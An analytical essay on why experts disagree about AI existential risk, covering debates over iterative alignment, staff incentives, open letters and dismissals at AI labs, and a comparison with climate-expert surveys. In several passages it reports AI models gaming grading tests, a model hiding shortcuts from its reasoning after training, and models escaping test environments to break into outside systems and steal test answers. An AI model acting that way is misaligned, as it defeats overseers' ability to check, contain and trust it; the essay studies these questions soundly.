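The engineers' strongest argument doesn't depend on current models being safe. Cars, planes and electrical systems became safer because people used them, saw them fail and improved the next version. Barnett and colleagues say that language models from GPT-1 to GPT-5 likewise became much better at following instructions because developers released them and patched the problems, without any general solution to alignment.

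Abstract arguments have a poorer record. According to Barnett and colleagues, Yudkowsky and Soares didn't foresee language models or predict that models this capable would be fairly easy to make friendly, then said their theory had been compatible with the results all along. An engineer can reasonably trust a method that has worked repeatedly more than a theory that explains each result only afterward.

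A theorist can accept that record and object that it comes from systems too weak to defeat their operators. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers can test their methods only before AI is able to kill everyone, but need those methods to work once it is. The book's online resources, which *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* reproduces in its comments, compare this with making a coworker the mock dictator of a town to see how he would govern a country. He knows that the townspeople can still throw him out, so his good behavior reveals little. If he turns out to be a tyrant once he controls a real army, nobody can repeat the experiment.

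Barnett and colleagues deny that a sharp line separates the two periods. They point out that Microsoft is too powerful for anyone to switch off easily but far too weak to take over the world. They argue that AI systems will also spend time in that middle range, and that people can learn from what goes wrong there.

An alignment researcher in the same discussion gave the most detailed version of this reply. The researcher argued that developers will give successive models longer tasks and more responsibility, so disaster could arrive without warning only if every generation hid its intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else. The researcher expected larger and larger failures along the way, so if disaster came, humanity would have had "many shots and missed them all".

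Repeated testing is reassuring only to the extent that the tests fail for different reasons. Suppose, for illustration, that ten generations of models have hidden intentions, and developers have a 20 percent chance of detecting them in each. If the tests are independent, the probability that all ten generations escape detection is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11 percent. But if the developers' methods share a blind spot for this kind of deception and one generation escapes detection, the others probably will too.

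The book's defenders answered that gradual progress doesn't remove the problem, because the last model will still have an opportunity that no earlier one had. Another participant replied that a change of setting isn't always dangerous, since a machine built in America usually works in Australia. The first argument shows that developers must rely on an untested extrapolation, and the second shows that some untested extrapolations are safe, but neither establishes whether this one is.

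The researcher also conceded that people might explain away the warnings, and that if AI systems ran much of the world's infrastructure and all turned malicious at once, the damage could extend to extinction. One defender named results that would be encouraging, such as models that almost never fail safety tests they are capable of passing. The two sides still disagreed about whether warnings would come in time and whether companies would respond with anything better than a patch.

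Yudkowsky and Soares also claim more than they need to. In her review, *More Was Possible*, Clara Collier complains that they leave some premises unexplained. In the discussion under *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a reply to that review, a critic objects that the book argues current techniques will necessarily fail, when it could have argued that they might. The weaker claim is much easier to defend, and many people would still consider it reason enough to stop.

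### Who has to prove what

In *AI as Normal Technology*, a Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor apply the engineer's argument to institutions. They write that organizations will trust a system with important decisions only after it has worked reliably in less important ones. For example, if someone told a robot to get paperclips from a store as quickly as possible and it stole them, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. They treat deception as another engineering problem and note that developers can look inside a system they suspect.

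The best-known reply is *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, which also produced *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon becomes superintelligent. The reply argues that the least careful organizations, not the most careful, will determine how fast AI spreads. Its main example is Grok. The chatbot's developer released an untested update, took Grok down within hours and then put it back, and millions of people went on using it to check facts.

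Each side can cite the incident as evidence, as with Facebook's clicks. The release contradicts the idea that a system must earn trust before it reaches the public. The quick withdrawal is the kind of correction Narayanan and Kapoor expect, although the company's failure was unlikely to stop anyone from withdrawing the system.

The two sides disagree most deeply about what to do without proof. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could show whether it is. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth, until better measurements settled the matter. They consider the chance of nuclear war different because it reflects events that are still undecided. They don't think governments should base policy on estimates of AI risk, because those estimates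 rest on neither a record of similar cases nor a precise model.

The AI Futures Project replies that nuclear war estimates are also personal judgments. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a quarter of forecasts for a nuclear war before 2050 were below 16 percent and a quarter were above 40 percent. The project adds that Narayanan and Kapoor worry about AI eroding social trust, though nobody has a precise model of that either. This criticism is fair, because both sides' fears should meet the same standard of proof.

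The group's other example is the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. In March 2020, the economist Tyler Cowen described a split between "growthers", who extrapolated from the spread of the virus in Wuhan, and "base-raters", who thought that very bad outcomes were unlikely because the world seldom changes quickly. The growthers were right, but one case can't show how often such people are right, and the group itself mentions a false alarm, the 1910 scare over Halley's Comet. Its main argument is that being very unsure whether something is dangerous is no reason to act as if it were safe, and this doesn't depend on how often such warnings prove correct.

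Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to improve society's ability to withstand many kinds of shocks, and they oppose limits on who may have powerful AI mainly because such limits would concentrate power. A precaution that costs $1 and prevents a loss of $1,000 is worth taking if the probability of the loss is above 0.1 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept that arithmetic and reply that nobody knows whether the probability is that high, and that the precaution costs far more than $1 if AI turns out to be a normal technology. The two camps therefore disagree about how much harm a mistaken restriction would do, as well as about the size of the risk.

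The two sides disagree much less about current systems. At a workshop in July 2025, members of both camps looked for strongly held disagreements about the next few years and found none. Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, the essay that followed that November, states that alignment remains unsolved, that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, and that no current system should control critical infrastructure on its own. Narayanan and Kapoor even agree that AI able to do virtually everything people do would not be a normal technology if it arrived within a decade. They don't expect it so soon, because they think building it will require slow feedback from the real world. The two sides disagree about how to extrapolate from the present and who bears the burden of proof.

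### What 2025 and 2026 added

Some of the claims in these debates no longer hold up well. In 2019, LeCun could reasonably say that essentially no AI system was autonomous, but AI agents now carry out long tasks without supervision. On the other side, the old fear that a machine will disastrously misread a plain request is less common now. The alignment researcher who debated the book's defenders said that people in the field no longer really expect this. Russell's coffee robot example still applies because the robot in it understands the request.

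Models that game their grading have strengthened Russell's argument that competent people will set the wrong objective. Developers wanted working code but rewarded passing the tests, and some models learned to pass by cheating. Barnett and colleagues accept that this is a real risk with clear precedents, but they think developers can fix it. A finding that Google reported in October 2026 suggests that a fix can hide the problem instead of removing it. A training run had accidentally penalized a model for what it wrote about shortcuts in its reasoning. The model then mentioned shortcuts much less often, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them more than tripled.

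Both sides can find support in break-ins that happened during tests. In September 2026, Anthropic reported four incidents in which its models got into real outside systems during security exercises. The instructions described a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet, and the models discounted signs that their surroundings were real. The incidents weaken the assumption that a trial in a less important setting will stay there, as well as LeCun's confidence that nobody would forget the brakes. But Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in them and published them, so they are also the kind of visible, limited failure that the engineer's argument predicts.

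Both camps wrote in Asterisk that AI systems would probably still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. That forecast already looks too cautious, because AI systems had solved famous open problems in mathematics by late 2026. Faster progress has weakened the skeptics' case more than the other side's, because it leaves less time for step-by-step correction between versions. The claim about a single try remains untested, since no incident so far has involved a system that could have defeated everyone trying to stop it.

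### How debates select their speakers

Organizers and publishers choose famous people who disagree, so debates exaggerate the gap. A researcher who puts the risk at 5 percent, the median in Grace's surveys, would have been hard to place on either side in the Toronto debate. So would the respondents to Field's survey who thought catastrophic risks were overstated but still worth technical researchers' concern. A book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* also attracts more replies than one that argues for a 10 percent chance of that outcome.

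Public debates feature famous people, which also distorts who appears to be on each side. LeCun, Russell and Bengio are all AI researchers, so their exchange was among insiders. Narayanan and Kapoor argue against alarm but don't work at a frontier lab. These four debates are therefore poor evidence of what most practitioners think.

The joint essay probably overstates how much the two sides agree, because its contributors set out to list what they agreed on. Narayanan and Kapoor are less hopeful about a middle ground in their own follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, where they warn that people committed to one worldview find it hard to understand another.

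## Incentives and the public conduct of AI company staff

Many participants in these debates stood to gain from the positions they took. Yudkowsky and Soares had a book to sell, LeCun worked for Facebook when he defended its handling of clicks, and the founders of Mechanize earn their living from the kind of training Yudkowsky and Soares want to stop. According to the incentive explanation, such interests account for much of the difference between people's risk estimates.

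### Incentives that push both ways

Nearly everyone in the dispute has a reason to exaggerate the risk and a reason to play it down.

| Group | Reasons to state a higher risk | Reasons to state a lower risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI company staff | A dangerous product sounds powerful, which may raise the value of their shares | Salaries, shares and promotions depend on building and selling the product |
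| AI company executives | Investors may like dramatic claims, and regulation may burden small rivals more | Alarm may lead to strict rules, lawsuits or a ban |
| Competitors, including makers of open models | Rules that slow the leaders would help them catch up | The same rules could stop their own models |
| Safety organizations | Their donors worry about existential risk | Officials may dismiss them as extreme |
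| Authors and commentators | Frightening books sell | So do books and newsletters that debunk a scare |
| Academics | Funders offer grants for safety research | Colleagues may ridicule them |

Someone can explain any estimate of AI risk by saying only that people follow their interests. For example, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger posted his figure of more than 10 percent weeks before a stock market listing that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion, and that people widely saw the post as either a communications gaffe or calculated fear marketing. These two readings rest on opposite assumptions about what investors like to hear.

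To test whether incentives explain what staff say in public, researchers must first predict whether those incentives make staff sound more or less worried. If salaries and shares keep staff quiet, people should sound more worried after they leave, and those with the most to lose should speak least. If alarm raises a company's value, the largest shareholders should sound the most alarmed, at least until they sell. In the University College London survey, researchers at firms were more likely to say the public worries too much, which fits the first prediction better.

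### What people say and what they believe

An employee who privately puts the risk at 10 percent might say 2 percent in an interview. Another might come to believe the risk is 2 percent because that makes the job easier to live with. An anonymous survey could reveal the first employee's understatement but not the second's wishful thinking.

Jacob Coxon wrote in his resignation post, which VandeHei and Allen quote, that many executives and senior researchers choose their words "to sound sensible" in the press but express fear in private. VandeHei and Allen had been talking with dozens of people inside Anthropic and OpenAI for months, and found them increasingly "spooked". If both accounts are right, the companies' public statements understate how worried their staff are. But nobody can check Coxon's private conversations, and people who confide in reporters know their fears may end up in print.

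There were earlier signs of pressure to keep quiet. In June 2024, current and former employees of frontier labs published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", which VentureBeat reproduced. OpenAI replied that "rigorous debate is crucial" and pointed to its anonymous hotline, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). That August, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on staff who wanted to publish research on the risks of AGI. He said the company's communications and lobbying staff increasingly influenced decisions about what was appropriate to publish.

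Actions that require a personal sacrifice are better evidence of belief than statements that require none. If 5 percent of worried employees would give up their shares to warn the public, but only 0.1 percent of unworried ones would, seeing an employee do so multiplies by 50 the odds that this person is worried. If half of the worried employees and a quarter of the others would sign a letter their boss has already signed, a signature only doubles the odds. But personal sacrifices are rare, so they reveal little about how many colleagues share the belief.

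### Two departures

Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI, according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*. He was 75 and could have retired anyway, so leaving was probably not much of a sacrifice. His departure is still evidence that working at an AI company discourages people from speaking openly about risk, because he evidently thought that a job at Google limited what he could say. Since leaving, with no employer to protect, he has put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 10 to 20 percent.

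Coxon gave up more than other researchers who resigned over safety, most of whom had worked for years first and had presumably kept their shares. He resigned from Anthropic after four months, two months before his shares would have vested. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he was 27, had spent three years on pretraining research at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and said he was leaving the industry altogether. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

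Coxon still owns shares in OpenAI, which he also accused of acting irresponsibly. He could lose money on them if warnings scare investors or bring strict rules, and gain if warnings work as advertising. His post also made him famous. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported 142 million views for what it described as a "low-level" employee. He had arranged newspaper coverage in advance, so he wanted some attention, but Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thinks nobody involved expected so much. Lambert believes Coxon acted sincerely, and his judgment carries extra weight because he disagrees with Coxon, considers the chance of complete extinction too low to be worth discussing, and says the episode was bad for the field.

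Sincere insiders can be wrong. The computer scientist Cal Newport remembers hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain that runaway AI self-improvement was months away.

Coxon's complaint was also narrower than many headlines suggested. He told Axios he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety. He objected that staff who understand the danger keep working because they expect a less careful rival to get there first, and he argued that private companies should not decide this alone.

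### The July 2026 statement

On July 28, 2026, employees of several frontier labs published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories on the first day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who also signed, later put the total at about 1,337.

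The signatories wrote that there is "a real risk" of AI development accelerating "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and they gave no probability of catastrophe.

The timing fits a reaction to events better than a long-planned campaign, though it could be both. OpenAI had recently disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes widespread alarm about the incident inside and outside the labs.

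In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger thezvi reproduces Andrew Trask's comparison of the number of signatures on the first evening with the number of employees listed on LinkedIn.

| Company | Signatories | Employees on LinkedIn | Share who signed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |
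| All three | 1,095 | 26,259 | 4.2% |

Even if every later signatory worked at one of these three companies, the combined share would be only about 5 percent. LinkedIn is a rough source because some employees have no profile and some profiles are out of date. The third headcount is far too low to cover all of Google, so any signatories who work elsewhere in Google than DeepMind make that share too high.

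The share among researchers was probably larger, because the headcounts include salespeople, lawyers and recruiters. Nobody has published the real proportions, but if a third of each company's employees did technical work and all the signatories came from that third, the shares would be about 29 percent at Anthropic, 10 percent at OpenAI and 6 percent at Google.

Whether someone signed is also a poor measure of how much they fear AI. Leo Gao of OpenAI, who signed, described "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion". Another OpenAI signatory was "not in favor of stopping" and foresaw "a thousand beautiful futures". The blogger thinks the wording was deliberately vague so that people with very different views of the danger could sign. Nate Soares complained that the statement was "softpedaling", and someone who agreed could have refused to sign for that reason.

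Signing probably carried little risk for most people, since both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement. At Anthropic, where the chief executive and several co-founders signed, some employees may have felt more pressure to join in than to stay out. That could help explain why Anthropic's share was three times OpenAI's, but so could a tendency for more worried people to choose to work there. The prospect of a stock market listing can't easily explain the difference, because both companies were preparing for one.

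### Researchers who stayed

After Coxon resigned, several researchers still working at AI companies publicly supported him. Joe Benton, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called his account "broadly accurate", according to Fortune (2026). Hubinger wrote that Anthropic does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". He later clarified that current models pose a low risk compared with future self-improving ones.

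The high risk estimate in Hubinger's post might make Anthropic's products sound impressive. The post's admission that the company has no plan is harder to explain as marketing, because it makes Anthropic sound unprepared. Samuel Marks made a similar admission when he wrote that researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, notes that Marks was writing in a personal capacity.

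Later that month, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance that AI could lead to human extinction at 10 percent or more, without giving a date, and called that figure "ridiculously high". The suspicion about stock market listings applies less to his estimate, because Google's parent company has been publicly traded for two decades. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports that he was speaking in a video for Palisade Research, a safety nonprofit. Employees in the videos said that their fears were sincere and that labs celebrate the people who build new models more than those who urge caution.

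Palisade had its own reason to collect alarming testimony. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), its founder, the former Anthropic engineer Jeffrey Ladish, had concluded that the field had enough research and now needed people to explain it to the public. Palisade was therefore unlikely to invite a guest who thought the risk was negligible.

Hubinger, Marks, Benton and Nanda all work on safety, so their careers depend partly on other people taking the danger seriously. Statements from staff in other jobs, such as Coxon's, avoid that problem. Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) quotes a February 2026 post by Hieu Pham, an OpenAI employee: "I finally feel the existential threat that AI is posing." The word "finally" suggests he changed his mind on the job, which selection alone can't explain, but one post can't show how common such changes are.

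Estimates of 10 percent or more were already common in Grace's 2023 survey. But Hubinger's estimate is more extreme than it looks next to these, because it covers only extinction within ten years.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, three members of its safety team. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to investigate independently.

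OpenAI said it had found a "breach of trust" and violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It denied that it had fired the three safety researchers over "safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). It told Forlini (2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*) that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it did not disclose the specific reasons.

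The researchers disputed this. Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said OpenAI accused her of opening an executive's email. She said the company had given her access for recruiting, and its IT staff had not acted on her request to remove it. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. In a joint letter, they denied leaking concerns about the monitoring of OpenAI's Astra model to the press.

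Outsiders can't tell from the public evidence whether the dismissals were routine discipline or retaliation. OpenAI has an interest in claiming the first, and the researchers in claiming the second. The explanations given for the dismissals differ, which is consistent with either three separate violations or a search for pretexts. The researchers published the letter after losing their jobs, so they risked less than they would have by speaking out beforehand.

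Whichever account is right, the dismissals may affect what other employees say. The researchers wrote that abrupt terminations like theirs were "chilling the open culture" at OpenAI. An employee who saw a colleague lose a job after talking to an outside evaluator might keep quiet even if the colleague had broken a rule. If fewer OpenAI employees speak publicly about risk from now on, that won't be good evidence that fewer are worried.

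### Warnings as marketing

Kayser-Bril (2026) of AlgorithmWatch sets out the marketing objection in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry's most successful strategy*. Tobacco companies fought regulation by demanding more research into known harms, but Kayser-Bril argues that AI companies draw attention to hypothetical future harms instead, which makes discrimination and deepfakes look minor and suggests that only the makers of AI can control it. In March 2023, Elon Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new language models, but none of them observed it. Later that year, the president of the European Commission began to describe AI as an extinction risk, praised voluntary rules for AI companies and then pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI Act.

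The failure to observe the moratorium is the strongest evidence for this argument, since people who believed their own warning might have stopped. But they might also have believed it and kept going because they expected their rivals to. The weakening of the AI Act is less persuasive evidence, because companies could have lobbied for that without mentioning extinction.

Kayser-Bril himself points out that the nuclear industry always played down the risk of catastrophe. The industry had long experience of public fear and evidently thought it was bad for business. Critics have still accused Anthropic of "doom marketing". Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) recalled that charge in June, when Anthropic suggested a slowdown days after filing to go public.

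David Krueger replies, in remarks recorded on openparliament.ca, that these concerns are decades old and predate Anthropic and OpenAI. He grants that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to promote a product. The companies therefore didn't invent the concerns, but a company can still commercially exploit a fear that its staff sincerely hold.

If talk of extinction reliably attracted investors, more executives would presumably use it. In 2023, Satya Nadella of Microsoft said he was "not at all worried" about AGI, and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia said he had never worried about the technology. Sam Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" in 2015, before OpenAI had a product to sell. By late 2023, when OpenAI had a very successful product, he said he didn't think everyone would go extinct. He sounded alarmed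 again in September 2026, when OpenAI was expected to go public, but this was also soon after his company's models had hacked into another firm.

Ordinary employees gain very little from this kind of marketing. If a frightening post raised the value of a $2 trillion company by 0.1 percent, an employee with $2 million in shares would gain $2,000, while a founder who owned 2 percent would gain $40 million. The marketing explanation is therefore much more plausible for founders than for their staff. If it is right, founders should sound more frightened in public than in private, but Coxon reports the opposite about executives.

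Listing on a stock exchange also gives companies a legal reason to mention the danger. Anthropic plans to warn investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to The Jerusalem Post. This is an odd way to promote shares, and Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) called the possible end of civilization "a doozy of a risk factor". But the warning is weak evidence that the company believes it, because companies disclose even remote risks to protect themselves from later lawsuits.

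It is unclear whether the July statement is a bid for favorable regulation. A limit on frontier development would restrict the leading companies first and give others time to catch up, but it could also spare the leaders an expensive race and stop a rival from overtaking them. Zeteo says that OpenAI spends millions lobbying against greater AI regulation, which suggests that the company does not want more regulation in general, though it could still favor particular rules.

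### The companies' proposals to slow down

The same questions apply to what the companies proposed after Coxon resigned. Amodei argued in a September 12 essay that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. Altman and Musk also called for slower development, according to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*.

A company that calls for everyone to slow down gives up nothing until the others agree. A company that sincerely wanted a slowdown but feared losing the race would make that call, and so would one that only wanted to look responsible. Anthropic did commit to one step on its own, giving outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access to its systems. This could hurt the company, because the evaluators could report embarrassing incidents.

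Other actions were also costly. Both companies paused some training while they investigated their models' unauthorized break-ins, and OpenAI said in late September that it had held back a model more powerful than the ones it was releasing. But outsiders can't tell how much of the delay went beyond what any company would have needed to fix a faulty product. Both companies also launched new models in September.

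Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, described the companies' version of pacing as "don't speed up a lot". He thinks the companies exaggerate how much they need to coordinate, and that anyone doing something very dangerous should just slow down. A clearer test of the companies' sincerity would be whether they support a specific, binding limit that would delay their own next model.

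Governments that reject a slowdown also have interests, so their reactions are not much evidence about the risk. President Trump said he wanted to keep the US lead over China, and Beijing dismissed the companies' calls as "fearmongering".

### The employees nobody hears from

When Trask made his count, about 96 percent of the employees in it had not signed the July statement. Some may have disagreed with it, while others may have been too busy, afraid of attention or unaware of it. The people who post about extinction are an even smaller group, so readers can't tell from a hundred alarming posts how many of a company's employees are worried.

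Observers who know the labs disagree about the rest of the staff. Axios wrote in February 2026 that most people at these companies were still confident they could steer the technology without serious damage to society. Lambert thinks a substantial group shares Coxon's views but isn't sure it is a majority. He also thinks many lab employees, especially at Anthropic, work with a "religious energy" that distorts their judgment. Lambert has an interest of his own, because he supports open models, which a crackdown on AI could restrict.

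Coxon wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", but that Anthropic's staff understand the risks well. The difference in signing rates fits his description. If he is right, there may be no single "insider" view, and the majority who stayed silent at OpenAI may be less worried than those at Anthropic.

An anonymous survey of everyone at one company would reveal much more than another open letter. Anthropic's shares vest after six months, according to Coxon, which would also allow a test of the incentive explanation. Employees in their fifth and seventh months have had nearly the same experience, but only those in their fifth would forfeit all their shares by leaving. If both groups gave the same anonymous estimates but those in their seventh month spoke more freely in public, the shares would be affecting what employees say and not what they believe.

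## Expert disagreement about climate change

Climate change has divided experts along professional lines for longer than AI has, and experts know far more about the underlying facts. Thermometers have recorded the warming, and physicists understand how carbon dioxide traps heat. The remaining disagreements therefore help show how much professional background, incentives and ideology matter when much of the evidence is settled.

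### What warming would cost

In the early 1990s, the economist William Nordhaus interviewed 19 natural scientists, economists and other specialists about the damage global warming would do. *Expert opinion on climate change* (Nordhaus, 1994) describes both the range of their estimates and the difference between disciplines as enormous. *Climate Change Policy* (Roughgarden and Schneider, 1999) reprints the answers of the 18 who gave figures for economic losses. The table shows each group's average best guess of the share of world output that warming would cost.

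| Group | People | 3°C of warming by 2090 | 6°C of warming by 2090 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Natural scientists | 2 | 13.0% | 38.5% |
| Environmental economists | 3 | 6.6% | 13.3% |
| Others, mostly mainstream economists | 13 | 1.5% | 5.5% |

(For the last figure, the reprinted table gives an average of 3.9 percent, but the 13 individual answers in it average 5.5.)

At 3°C, the natural scientists' average was almost nine times that of the mainstream group, but it comes from only two people, whose best guesses were 21 and 5 percent. Still, both guesses were above all 13 answers from the mainstream group, the highest of which was 3 percent. If professional background made no difference, the chance of both natural scientists ranking above all 13 would be 1 in 105. The gap is therefore probably real, though its size is very uncertain. The environmental economists' average falls between those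 of the other two groups, but it doesn't reflect a shared middle view, since two of the three gave less than 2 percent and the third gave 16.3.

The disciplines plausibly started from different reference classes. Economists tend to look at how farms and industries have coped with different climates. For DICE, his model of the climate and the economy, Nordhaus began with an estimate that 3°C of warming would cost the United States 0.25 percent of its output. He raised this to 1 percent to allow for harms that are hard to price, and then to 1.33 percent for the world as a whole. His formula makes the loss grow with the square of the warming:

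loss = 1.33% × (warming ÷ 3°C)²

Doubling the warming to 6°C quadruples the loss to 5.3 percent, which is still a modest setback for a growing economy.

Natural scientists are more familiar than economists with ecosystems that collapse and climates that change abruptly. In 2008, the climate scientist Timothy Lenton and colleagues warned that projections of smooth change could give society a false sense of security, because parts of the climate system, including Arctic sea ice and the Greenland ice sheet, could reach a tipping point this century. Economists estimating the damage from climate change have typically assumed that no tipping point would come before 2100.

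The experts also disagreed about what to count as damage. Those who predicted large losses tended to expect a greater share of them to fall outside the national accounts, which leave out most of the value of species and ecosystems.

The choice of experts can change which policy is optimal in a model. When Roughgarden and Schneider put the natural scientists' estimates into DICE, the optimal carbon tax was about six times the one Nordhaus had calculated, which started at about $5 a ton. Nordhaus used a trimmed average of the survey, which dropped the three highest and three lowest answers. For 3°C of warming, this cuts the overall average from 3.6 to about 1.8 percent and removes both natural scientists' answers. Trimming protects an average from careless answers, but in a mixed group it can remove every answer from one profession. A trimmed average of AI risk estimates could exclude theorists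 in the same way if they were a small minority of the sample.

### Whether the gap has narrowed

Robert Pindyck, an economist at MIT, repeated the comparison with many more people in *The Social Cost of Carbon Revisited* (2018). In 2016, he contacted 6,833 researchers who had published highly cited work on climate change, and about 9 percent gave usable answers. They estimated how much climate change would reduce world output in 2066 and 2150 if governments took no further steps to cut emissions. Pindyck asked them to include indirect harms such as ecosystem destruction and higher death rates, which should have reduced disagreement about what counts as damage.

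Respondents also gave the probability that losses in 2066 would reach 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50 percent. Pindyck used these answers to estimate the social cost of carbon, the harm done by emitting a ton of carbon dioxide. He fitted a curve to the probabilities and calculated how much output the world would save by ruling out losses of 20 percent or more. Then he divided that saving by the emission cuts that respondents thought were needed to rule out those losses.

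| | Economists | Climate scientists |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Most likely loss of output in 2066 | 8.6% | 12.1% |
| Most likely loss of output in 2150 | 29.0% | 31.5% |
| Social cost of carbon, average of individual estimates | $174 | $316 |
| Social cost of carbon, one curve per group, extreme losses rare | $149 | $200 |
| Social cost of carbon, one curve per group, extreme losses more common | $348 | $270 |

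In Pindyck's survey, the climate scientists' estimate of the most likely loss in 2066 was only 1.4 times the economists', compared with almost nine times in Nordhaus's survey. The gap was smaller partly because Pindyck's economists had published on climate change, so they resemble Nordhaus's environmental economists, whose average estimate was half the natural scientists'. The questions also differed, since Nordhaus told people how much warming to assume and Pindyck let them judge that for themselves.

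If the gap did narrow, it seems to have done so mainly because economists' estimates rose. Natural scientists gave 13 percent in the first survey and 12.1 percent in the second, while economists went from 1.5 or 6.6 percent, depending on the group, to 8.6 percent for a date 24 years earlier.

Whether climate scientists or economists arrive at a higher social cost of carbon depends on the method. In the individual calculations, Pindyck gave everyone the same discount rate (the rate at which future losses count for less) and the same forecast of emissions growth. In the group calculations, he used each discipline's own averages, and the differences between those averages offset the climate scientists' expectation of greater damage. With the curve that makes extreme losses more common, the economists' figure was higher.

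Differences within each discipline were also large. After Pindyck removed the most extreme answers, estimates of the most likely loss in 2066 still ranged from 2 to 30 percent. Respondents who were more confident in their probabilities expected about the same most likely loss as everyone else, but they usually thought extreme losses were less likely, so the social cost of carbon implied by their answers was about half as high. Giving more weight to confident experts would therefore have led to a much lower recommended carbon tax.

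The Institute for Policy Integrity (2021) also ran a large survey, but only of economists. It invited 2,169 with doctorates, and 738 took part. They expected climate damage of about 5 percent of world output by 2075 if the current trend continued. That is 3.6 percentage points below the estimate from Pindyck's economists, and the gap between his economists and his climate scientists was about the same size. Evidently, the choice of question or sample can affect estimates as much as the respondents' discipline does.

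The economists in the 2021 survey widely agreed that cutting net emissions to zero by mid-century would probably be worth the cost. Journalists and policymakers, however, often portray economists as more conservative than scientists on climate policy, as the Institute for Policy Integrity noted in a 2015 report on an earlier survey. That survey went to everyone who had published on climate change in a leading economics or environmental economics journal since 1994.

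Pindyck would replace models like DICE with a simple calculation based on such expert opinions. Peter Howard and Derek Sylvan (2016), who wrote the report, instead propose using the opinions to set the models' most uncertain numbers. Either way, the result depends on which experts are invited to take part.

### Weather forecasters and climate researchers

Professions have disagreed about whether humans are causing global warming, as well as about what it will cost. Disagreement about the cost might only reflect how hard it is to predict an economy decades ahead, but there is much better evidence about the cause. In a 2009 survey of Earth scientists, 97 percent of the climate specialists who published mainly on climate change thought that humans had contributed, compared with 82 percent of the whole sample and 64 percent of meteorologists. *How do meteorologists fit into the 97% global warming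 consensus?* (dana1981, 2013) reports that the only group below the meteorologists was economic geologists, who study deposits of minerals and fuels, at 47 percent.

In *Meteorologists' Views About Global Warming*, Stenhouse, Maibach and colleagues (2014) examined why meteorologists disagree about climate change. They emailed members of the American Meteorological Society around the start of 2012, and 1,854 (26 percent) responded. The table shows the share who said that the world had warmed over the past 150 years, mostly because of human activity, grouped by what respondents had published in the previous five years.

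| Field | Published mostly on climate | Published mostly on other subjects | Published nothing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Climate science | 78% | 71% | 38% |
| Meteorology and atmospheric science | 61% | 57% | 35% |

Doing research mattered at least as much as field. People who had published nothing gave similar answers in both fields, although the climate science figure comes from only 26 people. Among meteorologists, those who published on other subjects were 22 points above those who didn't publish, a larger gap than the one between publishing meteorologists and publishing climate scientists.

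The share across all respondents was 52 percent, which led to headlines about skeptical meteorologists. Undark (2016) calls meteorologists' reputation for skepticism unfair, because the society's members range from climate researchers to people with no expertise in the subject. The surveys that combine all "AI experts" have the same weakness.

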